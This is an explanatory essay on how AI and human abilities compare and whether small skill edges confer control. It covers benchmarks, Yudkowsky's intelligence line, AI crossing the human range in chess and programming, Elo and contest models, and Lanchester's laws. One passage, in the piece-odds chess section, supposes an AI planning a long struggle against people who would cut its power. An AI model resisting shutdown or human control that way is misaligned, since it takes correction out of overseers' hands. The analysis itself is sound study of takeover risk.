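Even a perfect version of the scale would define the average human oddly, because the world's population includes babies and people with dementia. An AI could be above average for humanity and below average for working adults. Romero and colleagues reply that choosing a reference population is like choosing the length of the metre. Once the scale is fixed, one can put schoolchildren, surgeons and AI systems on it and compare them directly.

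### How uneven AI's abilities are

People and AI systems have such different strengths that the hardest tests for one are often not the hardest for the other. For example, AI still fails at most paid freelance work, although the people who do it are not exceptional. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

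The same announcement gives GPT-6 Astra about 21%. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by only five points on the ECI (174 to 169), but it produced nearly twice as many acceptable projects. A five-point lead shouldn't be assumed to have the same effect elsewhere, since the two companies may have put different amounts of effort into this kind of work. Still, the comparison shows that a gap that looks small on a general scale can matter a lot to someone who pays for results.

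François Chollet's ARC puzzles show how quickly a comparison between AI systems and people can change. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76% on the first version in December 2024, but only a few per cent on the second version, released the following March. At least two people had solved each puzzle in the second version. Since o3 and people had changed little in those three months, the drop came mostly from the new puzzles. A third version replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules players have to work out for themselves.

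A few researchers have also given AI systems the kinds of tests that biologists give to animals. In the Animal-AI Environment, an agent has to reach food in a simulated arena, for instance by going around a barrier or remembering where the food disappeared. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents. The agents did about as well as the children at simple navigation but much worse at detours and at keeping track of hidden objects. Both groups did badly at using tools.

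Those agents had learned by trial and error in the arena and could do nothing else. In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues let general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, control the agent instead, in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*. The models could complete some of the tasks without special training, but the children still did better. Although the models could pass professional exams, they had more trouble than a seven-year-old in finding a hidden object. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now far behind the best models, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do in the arena today.

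### What a single gap can mean

We could put people on the ECI by having them take the benchmarks, but their score would depend heavily on which benchmarks we used. GPQA Diamond would put experts below the leading models. The Remote Labor Index would put ordinary professionals above those models, because the best AI meets the standard set by the professionals' work only 41% of the time. No single value of C for "humans" fits both results, because people and language models often find different things hard.

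A gap between AI and people can still be meaningful if it is reported with the tasks, the success rate and the people's experience. For example, "GPT-5 succeeds half the time on self-contained software tasks that take an experienced developer who is new to the project two and a quarter hours" is useful and could be proven false, whereas "GPT-5 is at the level of a two-hour human" is too vague to test.

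Even an accurate average can mislead, because an AI that matches people on average could be useless at some tasks and unbeatable at others. In a job that needs many abilities at once, such as running a company, its weakest relevant ability may decide whether it succeeds, however good it is at chemistry. Its strongest ability may be all that matters when a problem needs one breakthrough, such as finding a flaw in a widely used program.

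Like IQ, these human-based scales have an upper limit. With a base of 10, a task that only one living person can do is at about level 10, and a task that nobody can do has no level. A time horizon has the same limit, since someone has to finish the task, or at least credibly estimate how long it would take. Above that limit, researchers can still compare AI systems with each other, but they can no longer use human results to measure how far the systems are above people.

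## How much people differ in ability, and what the differences bring them

AI systems can surpass any human standard of performance. How soon they do so in a given field depends on how long they take to get from the level of weak human performers to that of the best. Some people expect this progress to be very fast, because they think the differences between people are tiny compared with those between people and other minds.

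### Yudkowsky's line

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in his essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He says that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, followed by a long stretch for minds that don't exist yet. When he showed it at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

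Yudkowsky's reason is that the village idiot and Einstein have brains with the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum. He calls any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks" and says a chimpanzee's brain differs much more in design.

Matthew Barnett's *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* describes what the size of the human ability range would mean for AI. If AI progresses slowly from the level of the least able people to that of the most able, people will have plenty of time to see powerful AI coming. If the two levels are almost the same, AI will surpass the most able people soon after it matches the least able. Barnett quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects AI to continue past the human level without stopping.

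The line's weakness is that it has no units, since nobody knows how to measure distance between brain designs. Shulman's brain-size scale, a cruder measure, gives a different picture. It puts a chimpanzee about 12 standard deviations below the average person, which is about twice the gap between someone two standard deviations below average and someone four above.

### The case for a wide range

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that people differ enormously on the tasks we care about. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. With that gap, the beginner could expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at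 least ten times as productive as the least productive. All of these people chose their field, so the full human range must be wider.

AI Impacts also looked at how long machines took to cross the human range in games. In chess it was about 49 years, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A program played at beginner level in 1957, and in 2006 the program Rybka got a higher rating than any human had reached. Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 doesn't count as the end of the crossing, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go took more than 30 years, and AI Impacts gives a similar figure for draughts. In StarCraft, a strategy video game, AI took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level.

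Progress was much quicker in one of its cases, sorting photographs by what they show, where AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. That is a smaller gap in skill than the one between a beginner and a champion, but it was an early sign that board games might not be typical.

### How fast AI crossed the range after 2023

Programming contests are the best recent test, because people and AI systems can be rated on the same scale. The website Codeforces rates its contestants much as chess federations rate players. OpenAI reported a rating of 392 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Only about one user in nine had a lower rating, going by the table of user ratings in *CodeElo* (2025).

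OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives ratings of 808 for GPT-4o, 1,673 for o1 and 2,724 for an early version of o3. The o3 version's rating put it ahead of 99.8% of contestants, less than a year after GPT-4o came out.

In July 2026 an OpenAI system competed against the finalists at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. An OpenAI researcher said the company's systems couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the system also won the division for open-ended problems, in which OpenAI had come second the year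 before.

AI systems improved similarly at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. An OpenAI system was in the 49th percentile in 2024 and would have come sixth out of about 330 in 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that in 2026 a system built for the contest scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' rules, while the top human scored 498.27.

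In mathematics, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 in 2023 on the AMC 10, an American school contest, which is less than the 37.5 points given for a blank paper. Two years later, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. About 10% of the human contestants also reached the gold standard, and Dawn noted that five of them had full marks. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get all 42 points, in July 2026. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) credits a system from Huawei with full marks too.

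| Field | Stretch crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to the best human | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to above the best human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Sorting photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |
| Programming contests | Weak contestant to above the best human | 3 years 4 months |
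| School mathematics contests | Worse than a blank paper to full marks at the Olympiad | 3 years 4 months |

The last two figures run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to July 2026. The programming figure makes progress look slightly faster than it was, because specialized systems were ahead of GPT-4. One of these, AlphaCode 2, reached the 85th percentile in 2023 by generating up to a million candidate programs per problem. Counting from 2021, when language models first wrote useful short programs, the crossing took about five years.

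Even five years is much closer to Yudkowsky's prediction than to the decades that AI Impacts found in board games. But his reason doesn't explain the speed. Chess programs took 49 years to gain about 2,100 rating points, while OpenAI's models gained 1,900 on Codeforces in less than a year. The two rating systems aren't identical, but both ranges are wide, so the width of the range can't determine how long AI takes to cross it. The amount of computing power, money and training data used seems to matter much more.

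AI did not quite skip the range of human ability in these contests. For at least two years, some AI systems could beat most contestants but lost to the best. Contests also suit AI unusually well, because a computer can check most of the answers and developers can train AI on millions of them. AI still fails at most paid freelance work, which is messier.

### Broken rocket cars

Even if people have nearly identical brains, it doesn't follow that an AI developer will find it easy to get from a weak human's level to a strong one's. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. The slow cars are slow because something in them is broken, such as a fuel tank. Fixing the tank takes an afternoon, whereas designing a rocket car from scratch might take two centuries. So a builder whose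 own car can't yet keep up with the slowest one can't conclude that it will soon be fast.

Harmful mutations could have the same effect in people. Every child is born with some new mutations, and because a working brain depends on thousands of genes, some of these mutations make it work slightly worse. Natural selection removes harmful mutations over the generations while new ones keep appearing, so the population settles at a balance in which some people carry more of them than others. That balance depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm they do and how strongly selection favours intelligence. It doesn't depend on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so people would differ in ability whether that was easy or hard.

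Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI passed the ability level of a dead person long ago, but nobody concluded from this that it would soon do better than a living one.

How much of the variation comes from mutations is a separate question. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that general damage should make a person worse at nearly everything, yet some people are brilliant in many fields and hopeless at mathematics. This is evidence against the idea that all the damage is general, but it is less of a problem for Grace's argument, because damage can also affect only one function.

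A commenter asked Grace whether computers might also improve quickly as better instances of the same design. She thought this unlikely, since the best AI at any time is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and it would be strange if every copy of a good design were broken in some easily fixed way. Recent language models fit the commenter's suggestion better than she expected. OpenAI attributes much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to further training by trial and error and to more computing time per problem. In effect, the existing design had a lot of unused capability. This supports the view that AI will cross the human range quickly, but the evidence comes from AI rather than from the similarity of human brains.

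### Practice and learning ability

Barnett accepts the mutation argument and adds practice as a second explanation. Magnus Carlsen, who reached the highest chess rating of any human (2,882), has played for hours a day since he was five, while Barnett has hardly played. The gap in their chess skill therefore mostly reflects what they have learned, and Barnett thinks people's ability to learn varies much less. If he is right, people with equal background knowledge and motivation should pick up new tasks at roughly equal rates, which he suggests as a test.

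Practice alone doesn't seem to explain why some chess players become much better than others. In a 2007 study, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked Argentine players how much they had practised, and found that the hours needed to become a master ranged from about 3,000 to about 23,600. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues pooled the research on deliberate practice in 2014 and found that it explained 26% of the variance in performance at games, 21% in music and less than 1% in professions. Years of practice are hard to remember accurately, which would make practice look less important than it is, but memory errors are unlikely to explain all of an eightfold difference.

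Still, an eightfold difference is small compared with a gap at which one player almost never takes a point from the other. It is also small compared with the gap between people and AI in the number of games needed to learn Go. Barnett notes that the Go program AlphaGo played a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, a champion who had played about 50,000. AlphaGo therefore needed about 2,000 times as many games as Lee, while people differ much less from one another.

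### The width depends on the yardstick

Yudkowsky and AI Impacts can both be right, because they measure different things. Compare a chess beginner with Carlsen. Their brains have practically the same design, but Carlsen is more than 2,000 rating points ahead. By 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3,558, so the human range took up about three-quarters of the distance from beginner to the best machine. That is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's drawing. (Chess may be unusual in this, since perfect play sets a limit and strong programs often draw.)

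The human range can also be measured by how long developers take to cross it. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, but it took another half a century for programs to match the best players. In programming contests, crossing the range took a few years. This measure is the best one for estimating how much warning people will get, but it varies more than tenfold between fields.

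A modest difference in ability can produce a huge difference in output. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight separate skills, such as picking a good problem, recognizing a result and writing it up. If one scientist is 50% better than another at each, and the effects multiply, the first will publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8). So a tenfold gap in productivity doesn't show that one scientist has ten times the ability of the other.

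### What test scores predict

The natural way to test whether greater ability brings control over others is to see whether more able people have more money and hold higher office. The best data come from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take a cognitive test for military service, and researchers can link their scores to their later careers.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues, 2023) followed about 59,000 of these men. Men with higher wages had higher scores on average, up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

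In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Renée Adams and colleagues (2018) used scores for more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, again about one standard deviation above average and about the same as a doctor. These executives were roughly half a standard deviation ahead of doctors in height and in non-cognitive ability, which a psychologist judged in an interview. Combining all three traits put the median executive in the top 5%. But 5% of a million men is 50,000, far more than the number of large companies in Sweden.

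Politicians also score above average. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, studied all of Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament. The politicians were smarter and better leaders than the people they represented, and those in higher offices scored higher. This was true even in comparisons within families, so a privileged upbringing can't be the whole explanation.

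Test scores are less closely related to wealth than to income. Jay Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, used a survey of 7,403 Americans in their forties. Test scores had a correlation of 0.30 with income but only 0.16 with wealth, and the relation with wealth disappeared after he controlled for other factors.

To see what correlations of that size imply at the extremes, suppose the relation is a straight line and both quantities follow a bell curve. The ablest person in a million would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in ability. With a correlation of 0.30, that person's expected income would be 1.5 standard deviations above average, higher than about 93% of people's. With 0.16, the same person should expect to be richer than about 78% of people. In reverse, a correlation of 0.30 gives the highest earner in a million an expected IQ of about 122, which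 is clearly above average but lower than the IQs of thousands of people in any large city.

### Gifted children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, is evidence that ability keeps mattering above a fairly modest level, though those results might suggest otherwise. It recruited children who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test at about 13. Four decades later, David Lubinski and colleagues (2014) reported on 1,650 of them, all in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. Together they had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, and 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies.

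These rates are far above those of the general population. Even within the top 1%, the highest-scoring quarter later earned more doctorates and patents than the lowest-scoring quarter. Still, almost 98% of the group did not become top executives. The children were volunteers whose families had entered them for a hard test, so their ability was probably not their only advantage.

Together with the Swedish results, this suggests that great ability helps people make discoveries more than it helps them gain command over others. A mathematician can prove a theorem without the kind of approval that a person needs from a board to become chief executive.

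### Luck, other traits and restricted range

To explain the plateau among top earners, Keuschnigg and colleagues favour family background and the tendency of early success to breed more success, which would let luck at the start of a career grow into a large difference in pay. Another possibility is that many of the most able people could earn more but prefer jobs, such as research, that pay less than finance.

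Non-cognitive traits matter too. Erik Lindqvist and Roine Vestman (2011) used the same Swedish military records and found that men who ended up unemployed or with very low earnings mainly lacked traits such as persistence and emotional stability, rather than cognitive ability. Among skilled workers, cognitive ability predicted wages better than non-cognitive traits did.

Restricted range is a more technical problem. When everyone in a sample has similar ability, ability can't explain much of the difference in their results, even if each extra point helps as much as it does in the whole population. If ability and success correlated at 0.5 in the whole population, the correlation among the top 1% in ability would be only about 0.18. A researcher who studied only professors could easily conclude that intelligence has little to do with being a good professor.

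This doesn't justify the claim that ability is the main source of income and wealth, because Zagorsky's sample and the Swedish ones covered nearly the whole range of ability. But if Yudkowsky is right that all humans are close together on the line, every study of people covers only a narrow range of ability, and none can show the effects of a much larger gap.

The objection has some force. Zagorsky estimated that one extra IQ point brought between $234 and $616 a year, with other factors held constant. Extending this estimate down to chimpanzees gives absurd results. The best estimate from brain size put them 42 IQ points below the human average, which would mean a chimpanzee earns only about $10,000 to $26,000 a year less than an average person. No chimpanzee can hold a job or own a bank account, partly because of the law but mostly because chimpanzees lack language and other things that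 every worker in the survey had.

Extending the line upwards is no more reliable. On that line, a mind 100 points above the average would earn an extra $23,000 to $62,000 a year, which is surely too little if it could do things that no human can do and could keep the proceeds. But that judgement is a guess about abilities outside the data, and the line's failure below the human range doesn't show whether it is too high or too low above that range. The human studies do count against the narrower claim that a lead of one or two standard deviations is enough to put someone in charge, because millions of people have such a lead over the average and most of them work for someone else.

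## When a small edge in skill wins a contest

A lead of one or two standard deviations rarely puts a person in charge of others, but in some contests a much smaller lead wins almost every time. The value of a lead depends on how often the two sides meet, how much luck is involved, what resources each side has, and whether the task leaves room to do better.

### Elo ratings and repetition

Chess is the easiest place to start, because Elo ratings convert a lead in skill into a predicted result. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player can expect to score

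expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%.

If we ignore draws, a player with a 100-point lead still loses more than a third of single games. But that player wins a 21-game match about 91% of the time, because luck mostly cancels out over many games while the edge in skill adds up.

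| Rating lead | Wins one game | Wins best of 21 | Wins best of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 points | 55% | 68% | 84% |
| 100 points | 64% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 200 points | 76% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 400 points | 91% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The match figures assume that there are no draws, the games are independent, and neither player's skill changes. Draws help the stronger player in a long match. If the 64% is made up of 40% wins, 48% draws and 12% losses, the stronger player wins the 21-game match about 96% of the time.

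The other two assumptions matter more outside chess. A weaker side that learns from its defeats can close the gap. If one piece of luck, such as a stolen codebook in a war, affects every round, more rounds won't cancel it out. The stronger side also has to survive its losses. If the loser of the first game is eliminated, the weaker player has a 36% chance of winning the contest, however many games the organizers planned.

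Much weaker players do sometimes win single games. *Greatest Olympiad Underdogs* (Ris, 2026) describes an upset across a gap of almost 600 rating points, in which one oversight lost a winning advantage. *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (Ris, 2026) describes a young Thai player's win over the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. The Elo formula gives the underdog about 3% in the first case and roughly 1% in the second. A few results like these are to be expected because so many lopsided games are played every year.

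### How long skill takes to show in poker

The cards in poker add much more luck to each round. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, used records of 77 million hands of online poker to estimate how long skill takes to show. They ranked players by their results over six months and took the top and bottom 1%. They then compared the two groups' winnings in random samples of hands from the next six months, repeating this 25,000 times for each sample size.

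| Hands played | How often the better group was behind |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 4% |

Potter van Loon and colleagues say skill outweighs chance once the better group is ahead more than 75% of the time. If skill decided half of all comparisons and a coin toss decided the rest, the better group would be ahead in 75% of them. The better group passed this threshold after about 1,500 hands of poker, or 19 to 25 hours of play at one table. The same difference in skill corresponds to an Elo gap of about 20 points over 10 hands and 550 over 10,000.

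Halving the difference in skill quadruples the number of hands needed to reveal it, because the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of hands, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. When the researchers compared the best and worst tenths of players instead, the difference took about 6,500 hands to show. These figures are probably too high for direct contests, because the two groups mostly played other people rather than each other.

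By the same arithmetic, an investor's small edge can take years to show. Suppose a fund manager beats the market by two percentage points a year on average, and luck moves each year's result by about ten points either way. She would need about 11 years to have a 75% chance of being ahead of the market. A small edge adds up only when a contest is repeated. A poker player can play 1,500 rounds in a week, but a country may fight only a few major wars in a century.

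### The contest success function

Economists use a contest success function to describe how strongly an advantage affects the result. In the most common version, if one side puts in resources x and the other y, the first side wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

With r = 1, this works like a raffle, where someone with 11 tickets against an opponent's 10 has a 52% chance of winning. With r = 30, someone with the same 10% advantage wins about 95% of the time.

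| r | Chance of winning with 10% more | Chance of winning with twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% |
| 30 | 95% | almost 100% |

Whether small gaps matter in a given field therefore depends largely on the size of r. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions* that a low r means a noisy contest. As r approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which what anyone puts in makes no difference, while as r approaches infinity, whoever puts in slightly more always wins.

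The Elo formula is the same function with the resources replaced by their logarithms. A 10% advantage in x is worth about 17r Elo points. If that advantage gives a 100-point lead, which wins 64% of games, r is about 6. If the same advantage wins 91% of 21-game matches, r is about 24. The value of r therefore depends on both the activity and the number of rounds.

The formula works only for things measured on a ratio scale, such as money, soldiers or computing power. For IQ or the Epoch Capabilities Index, it makes more sense to calculate the chance of winning from the difference in points, as in the Elo formula.

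Estimates of r from real contests are scarce. Jia and colleagues point out that researchers can rarely observe effort directly and have to use substitutes, such as troop numbers or casualties. Effort also changes with the score. Coaches often rest their best players once a basketball game is decided, which makes the winning team look as if it needed less effort than it did. In a study of American professional basketball, Jia excluded games in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, as well as games from the last weeks of the season, when some teams had nothing left to play for. If r is this hard to estimate in a sport with thousands of recorded games, any value assumed for a conflict between people and AI is a guess.

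The formula also implies that a side that puts in nothing loses everything, even if its opponent puts in almost nothing. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, criticizes this and proposes a version that depends on the difference between the two sides' resources, which has the same S-shape as the Elo curve. In one of his examples, the prize is worth four times as much to one side as to the other, and the less interested side puts in nothing but still keeps about 7% of it.

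Hirshleifer expects the first version to apply on an open battlefield where both sides know everything, and the second where there are places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. Most real conflicts are closer to the second, so even a very large advantage may leave the loser with something.

### How much material skill is worth

Players can win at chess by having more pieces or more skill, so handicap games are a way to compare the two. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has developed versions of its program that start the game without a knight, a rook or a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the scores of the first two grandmaster matches. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reported the next two results in an online discussion with Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical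 match* (2025). Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) gives the scores against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players.

| Date | Program plays without | Opponent | Time for each human player | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | David Navara | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang | Fast games | 4½–9½ |
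| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 4½–3½ |
| January 2025 | Knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | ½–8½ |
| Mid-2025 | Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 4½–9½ |
| Mid-2025 | Queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (about a minute) | Drawn |
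| November 2025 | Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Queen (human gives up a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 20–14 |

In fast games, even an extra knight or rook isn't enough for some of the world's best chess players to beat the program Leela Chess Zero. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. The version of Leela that starts without a rook performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, so the extra thinking time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans.

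The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that someone close to the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, can break even in blitz against its program when the program plays without its queen. The program lost to Xiong even with the smaller handicap of a queen for a knight. But Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several other grandmasters failed to beat it in that challenge, and that many players couldn't win endgames when they were "only" a piece ahead.

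A modest advantage in resources can make up for a very large gap in skill. The best chess program of 2020 was rated about 950 points above a grandmaster with a rating of 2600, who could expect to score about one point in every 240 normal games against it. Given time to think, the same grandmaster apparently needs only an extra knight, about 8% of an army by the traditional values of the pieces, to make the contest even. The comparison is rough, because the program that plays these handicap games moves quickly and runs on a home computer.

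The program doesn't simply play the best moves. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says creating and maintaining tension matters much more when a player starts with fewer pieces. Kaufman adds that the program should avoid even trades, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. The people who won in Jerusalem did the opposite and simplified the game until their extra rook decided it. They also had to play almost perfectly. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with more than 90%.

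This suggests that, in general, the side with more skill benefits from a complicated contest and the side with more resources benefits from a simple one, so it matters who chooses the kind of contest. An AI that was good at planning but had few resources would presumably prefer a long, complicated struggle, while people who controlled its power supply would prefer to cut the power.

The amount of skill that an extra piece can offset also changes. With an extra knight, Navara beat the program easily in March 2024, but nine months later Liang, who had almost the same rating, lost badly with the same advantage. In between, the developers had switched to a neural network trained specifically for handicap games. The queen-for-knight version improved too. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put it at about 2250 on Lichess's rapid scale when it was new, and by 2026 Kaufman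 thought 2800 was fair for blitz. The two scales aren't identical, but most of that rise must reflect stronger play.

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts, as a handicap. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, despite giving him two extra stones. In December 2019 the retiring champion Lee Sedol played three games against the South Korean program HanDol. With a two-stone handicap he won one game and lost one, and he lost the game without a handicap. Two stones therefore seem to have been close to a fair handicap for the best human players against programs of that period, although this is too few games to be sure.

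A player who knows the right weakness in an opponent may not need a handicap. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games on equal terms against a leading Go program. Researchers had trained another program to search for flaws in its play, and Pelrine copied the trick it found. An Elo rating predicts results against ordinary opponents, but it is a poor guide when the opponent has found a flaw like this.

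### Numbers against quality

In war, one side can have far more fighters than the other, and the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a famous formula for how much this matters in 1914. Suppose two forces of sizes A and B shoot at each other, and each soldier puts a or b enemies out of action per hour. Their losses are then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, and whichever side has the larger term wins. In other words,

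fighting strength = quality × number²

A force half the size of its enemy needs four times the quality to match it. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more people.

If 1,000 soldiers fight 500 equally good ones to the end, the larger force wins with about 866 left. If another 500 enemies then arrive, it beats them too, with about 707 left. An army that arrives in two halves therefore loses heavily to an equal army that stays together.

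A small edge in quality is also very valuable in this model. If two forces are the same size but one is 10% better, the better one destroys the other and keeps 30% of its own soldiers. The equations include no luck, so the better side always wins. Hirshleifer points out that this makes Lanchester's model the extreme case of the contest success function, with an infinite r.

The square law holds only if every fighter can aim at any enemy and switch targets after a hit. If fighters have to meet one at a time, as in a narrow pass, or fire blindly into an area, the linear law applies, and strength is only quality times number. A force half the size of its enemy then needs only twice the quality to match it.

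Neither law has fitted real battles well. Johnson (1990), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, found that the square law had mostly failed to fit historical data. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from that entire Second World War campaign, including air attacks, and neither law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used detailed daily figures and found that many versions of the equations fitted about equally well, but none of the basic laws fitted particularly well. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on the institute's historical data, eight of them by outside researchers, and none could establish the square law.

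These failures aren't surprising, because real soldiers take cover, retreat, run out of ammunition and receive reinforcements. They don't show that numbers are unimportant, but they do show that the square law is too unreliable for calculating how much better a small force has to be to win, or how dangerous a large number of AI copies would be.

### Whether there is room to do better

Extra skill also stops helping once a task leaves no room for improvement, as in noughts and crosses, where even a careful child can always draw. Draughts is much harder, but the best human player, Marion Tinsley, came very close to perfect play, losing only a handful of games in more than 40 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so even a perfect program can't beat a person who makes no mistakes.

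Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts list of counterarguments that some real tasks leave little room to improve on what people can do. People can already solve a Rubik's cube reliably, so a machine can't be much more reliable. If forks are already 95% as good as they can be, a superhuman designer can add only the last 5%. Very complicated tasks can also leave little room for improvement. Weather is chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting measurements grow quickly, and Grace doubts that AI could forecast it much further ahead than people can.

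She expects more room to improve on human performance where people use inefficient methods. For example, people are slow at mental arithmetic because they can hold only a few digits in mind, and calculators easily overtook them. She also expects more room where thinking time is the main limit and finishing twice as fast is twice as good. Medicine benefits less from fast thinking, presumably because researchers running a trial still have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

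Researchers have measured headroom in only a few fields. It is large in chess, where even at his peak Magnus Carlsen could have expected to score only about 2% against the best program of 2020. In programming, OpenAI's system solved all the algorithm problems at the 2026 AtCoder finals, so the contest can't measure how much better a system could do. Microsoft's medical system did far better than generalist physicians on very hard cases, but a perfect doctor could beat it by only 17 points on that test.

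The skills that matter most for power, such as persuading voters, running a government or planning a war, have no equivalent of a chess rating, so Grace's guess that there is a lot of room to improve at them is hard to test. Even if people have plenty of room to improve at politics, the world's unpredictability can still limit how far ahead anyone can usefully plan.

Competitive tasks are a special case because being better than one's opponent always helps, so an AI could consistently beat people. But the advantage lasts only until the opponent improves too. If both sides in trials had superhuman lawyers, as AI Impacts imagines, the verdicts might be much the same as before.

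## How culture widened the gap between humans and other apes

Over many generations, a group can gain or lose skills, so small differences in how well its members learn from each other may grow into large differences in what the group can do. Many researchers think this is how humans came to dominate other apes. In their view, the main difference is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that grow over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

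### Modern brains came long before power

Human brains reached about their present size roughly 300,000 years ago, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) gives the dates for the toolmaking steps in this timeline.

| Years ago | Development |
|---|---|
| 3.4 million | Australopithecines use stone flakes |
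| 2.5 million | *Homo habilis* makes stone tools |
| 1.8 million | Hand axes |
| 300,000 | Wooden spears, dwellings with hearths, brains of about modern size |
| 90,000–65,000 | Abstract art and barbed bone harpoon points in Africa |
| 45,000–35,000 | Needles, drills and other specialized tools, materials carried over long distances |
| 12,000 | Farming |
| 5,000 | Writing |

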